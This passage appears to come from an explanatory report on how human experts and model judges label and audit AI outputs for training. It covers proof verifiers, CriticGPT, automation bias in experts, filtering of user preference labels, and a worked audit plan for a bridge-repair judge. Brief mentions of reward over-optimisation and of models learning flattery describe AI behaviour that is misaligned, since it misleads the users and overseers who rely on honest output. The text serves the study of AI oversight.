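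4. The researchers added this check to the verifier's reward. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checking model, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

The verifier then provided the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As the problems became harder and the errors subtler, experts needed more time to label new proofs. At first the verifier helped them by pointing out possible flaws. Later the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the checking model examined every analysis that reported a flaw. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis had given it, provided that enough of the analyses giving that score passed the check. If the check confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

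The automated process replaced human labellers entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They give no figures, so readers can't tell how many labels the experts checked or how often they disagreed with them.

The finished model provides better evidence. Experts graded its best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The automatic labels were evidently good enough to help train a strong model, even if some were wrong.

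Repeated checking catches only flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 30% of the time, the chance that eight independent analyses all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, the proof will receive a 1 however many analyses are run. In the last two rounds, the researchers presumably discarded the unclear cases, although expert verdicts on those might have been the most useful for training the verifier.

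Mathematics also suits this method unusually well because experts largely agree on what makes a proof complete, and confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers by different clinical philosophies would have given a verifier a much less consistent standard.

### Model critiques and the expert's decision

Experts can also make every judgment themselves, with help from a model that looks for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded those bugs, and then rated critiques of the code. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT on those ratings through RLHF.

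The code reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, but CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than they did. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

Newer systems still miss some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were passages deleted from the papers, so an expert who reads only the AI's list of problems would be likely to miss what an author has left out. The study didn't count false alarms.

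Experts' measured gains from seeing model feedback are modest. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored videos of lessons, then saw a model judge's scores and reasons and could change their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. However, a researcher had set the correct scores after reading the model's comments, so some of the improvement may be movement towards the model's opinion. These figures also exclude items where the researchers had planted a wrong model score. The experts were only moderately good at spotting those errors. Given one planted error and one sound score, the error could be identified from their agreement ratings about 77% of the time.

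AI advice can also turn correct judgements into wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

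Shi and colleagues found a much larger effect among online workers. On questions that the model got wrong, workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its three most likely answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% when the model split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy rose on questions that the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% and 64.5% with it). A developer who checked only the overall figures wouldn't notice that people had become much worse at correcting the model. However, the researchers did not assign workers to the conditions in a way that could prove that the help caused the drop.

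The kind of help raters receive affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on sentences their model was unsure about. Search results with selected quotations helped people when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the model's reasoning and verdict were added, people tended to accept its mistakes. With quotations only, routing reached an overall accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3%. But once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full analysis with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

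The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A form that already contains the model's verdict, which the expert can accept with one click, therefore makes the expert less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

### Users' choices

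Users are another source of labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their request, but nobody pays them to read carefully, and a developer can't insert test questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

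P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model 70% of the time. A user who clicks at random would pick it 50% of the time. An algorithm uses each user's past choices to estimate their attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, and the developer keeps only the labels of attentive users. In the researchers' experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the labels.

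The method needs a long record of each user's choices. Over 20 choices, a user clicking at random has a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times, and an attentive user has about a 39% chance of picking it fewer than 14 times. The method can also misclassify users as careless when their unusual needs give them good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers.

Interpreting users' choices also requires knowing μ. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be attentive users who see a small difference (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or careless users who would see a large difference if they paid attention (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to find out which. So for a new capability, experts have to judge some outputs first. Even attentive users may prefer flattery, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

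### A worked example: repair plans for a city's bridges

Suppose a new model can write ten-year repair plans for all the bridges in a city, using inspection records, drawings and sensor data. No earlier model could do this, and the city's engineers have always planned for a few bridges at a time, so there is no reference plan. Each plan contains hundreds of decisions, such as whether to replace a joint now or wait. The procedure below combines findings from separate studies but has not itself been tested, and the numbers of plans, decisions and labels are invented.

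Three engineers first read each of 20 plans independently, without seeing any model's opinion. They note every fault, including anything that seems wrong for reasons they can't explain. If each assessment takes 4.3 hours, as reviews of a scientific paper did, the reading takes 258 hours and costs about $26,000 at $100 an hour. The number of plans is a guess. Programs check whatever they can calculate, such as budgets and load limits. The studies of AI advice are good evidence for having the engineers read unaided. The evidence for recording concerns they can't explain is much weaker, because it comes mainly from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o.

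**The engineers and the city settle the standard.** The engineers discuss their disagreements, and the city sets priorities, such as how much traffic disruption is acceptable to reduce a small risk. The engineers then turn the standard into narrow questions and answer them for each of 600 decisions. Evidence from medicine and business suggests that experts agree more on narrow questions. Leaving the priorities to the city is a judgement about who has the authority to set them.

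**The developer tests the model judge from the start.** The developer sets aside 200 of the 600 labelled decisions at random and never shows them to the judge. The other 400 are probably too few to train a reward model, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The first judge is therefore an ordinary language model that receives the relevant inspection records, the engineers' questions and the most similar labelled decisions. Experiments support giving it both the records and the examples. Once the engineers have labelled a few thousand decisions, the developer trains a judge on those labels.

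The judge takes over a type of question only if it matches individual engineers on the 200 reserved decisions about as often as they match one another. It must also find most of the faults the engineers planted, including missing information. This rule is an inference. Agreement among several model judges would be a poor substitute. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had groups of three models discuss their labels for texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models came to agree almost completely, but many of the labels they agreed on were wrong.

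**Engineers keep auditing the judge for as long as it is in use.** Suppose the judge disagreed with the engineers on 10% of the reserved decisions and now labels 10,000 decisions in each round of training. In every round, engineers label a random 300 of those decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the disagreement rate is still 10%, they should find about 30 disagreements. The developer sets the limit at 42, or 14%. A round would reach that limit by chance less than 2% of the time if the true rate were still 10%, and about 97% of the time if it had risen to 18%. An audit of 300 decisions is almost as precise when the judge has labelled a million decisions as when it has labelled 10,000. The engineers' labels can also be used to correct the judge's average score through prediction-powered inference.

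A random audit can easily miss rare but dangerous mistakes. If 300 checks find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 decisions in a round. Engineers therefore check another 100 decisions that look suspicious, for example because two judges disagree. These extra checks don't count towards the error rate. At 15 minutes each, the 400 checks take 100 hours and cost about $10,000. The probabilities follow from standard statistics, but the size of the audit and the limit of 42 are choices that depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

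**Some events bring the engineers back.** The developer stops training on the judge's scores for the affected decisions when any of these happens:

| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| An audit finds 42 or more disagreements | Inference, from the error rate the city will accept |
| The developer releases a stronger planning model | Evidence that judges lose accuracy on stronger models' answers, though only from exam and competition questions |
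| The judge's scores rise while the engineers' ratings stay flat or fall | Evidence from several studies of reward over-optimisation |
| A decision resembles none of the labelled examples | Inference, from how retrieval works |
| Engineers begin to disagree with one another more often | Inference, since the standard may need another decision |
| An engineer finds one serious fault of a new kind | Inference, supported by the GPT-4o episode |

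Suppose the next version of the model saves money by postponing repairs on bridges with little traffic. One of these bridges is the only ambulance route to a village. None of the engineers' questions covers emergency access, so the judge approves the decision. An audit might include only two or three such cases, far below the limit of 42, but an engineer who notices one can stop the process. The engineers then read a new set of plans without help, add a question about emergency access, and label new decisions to retrain the judge.
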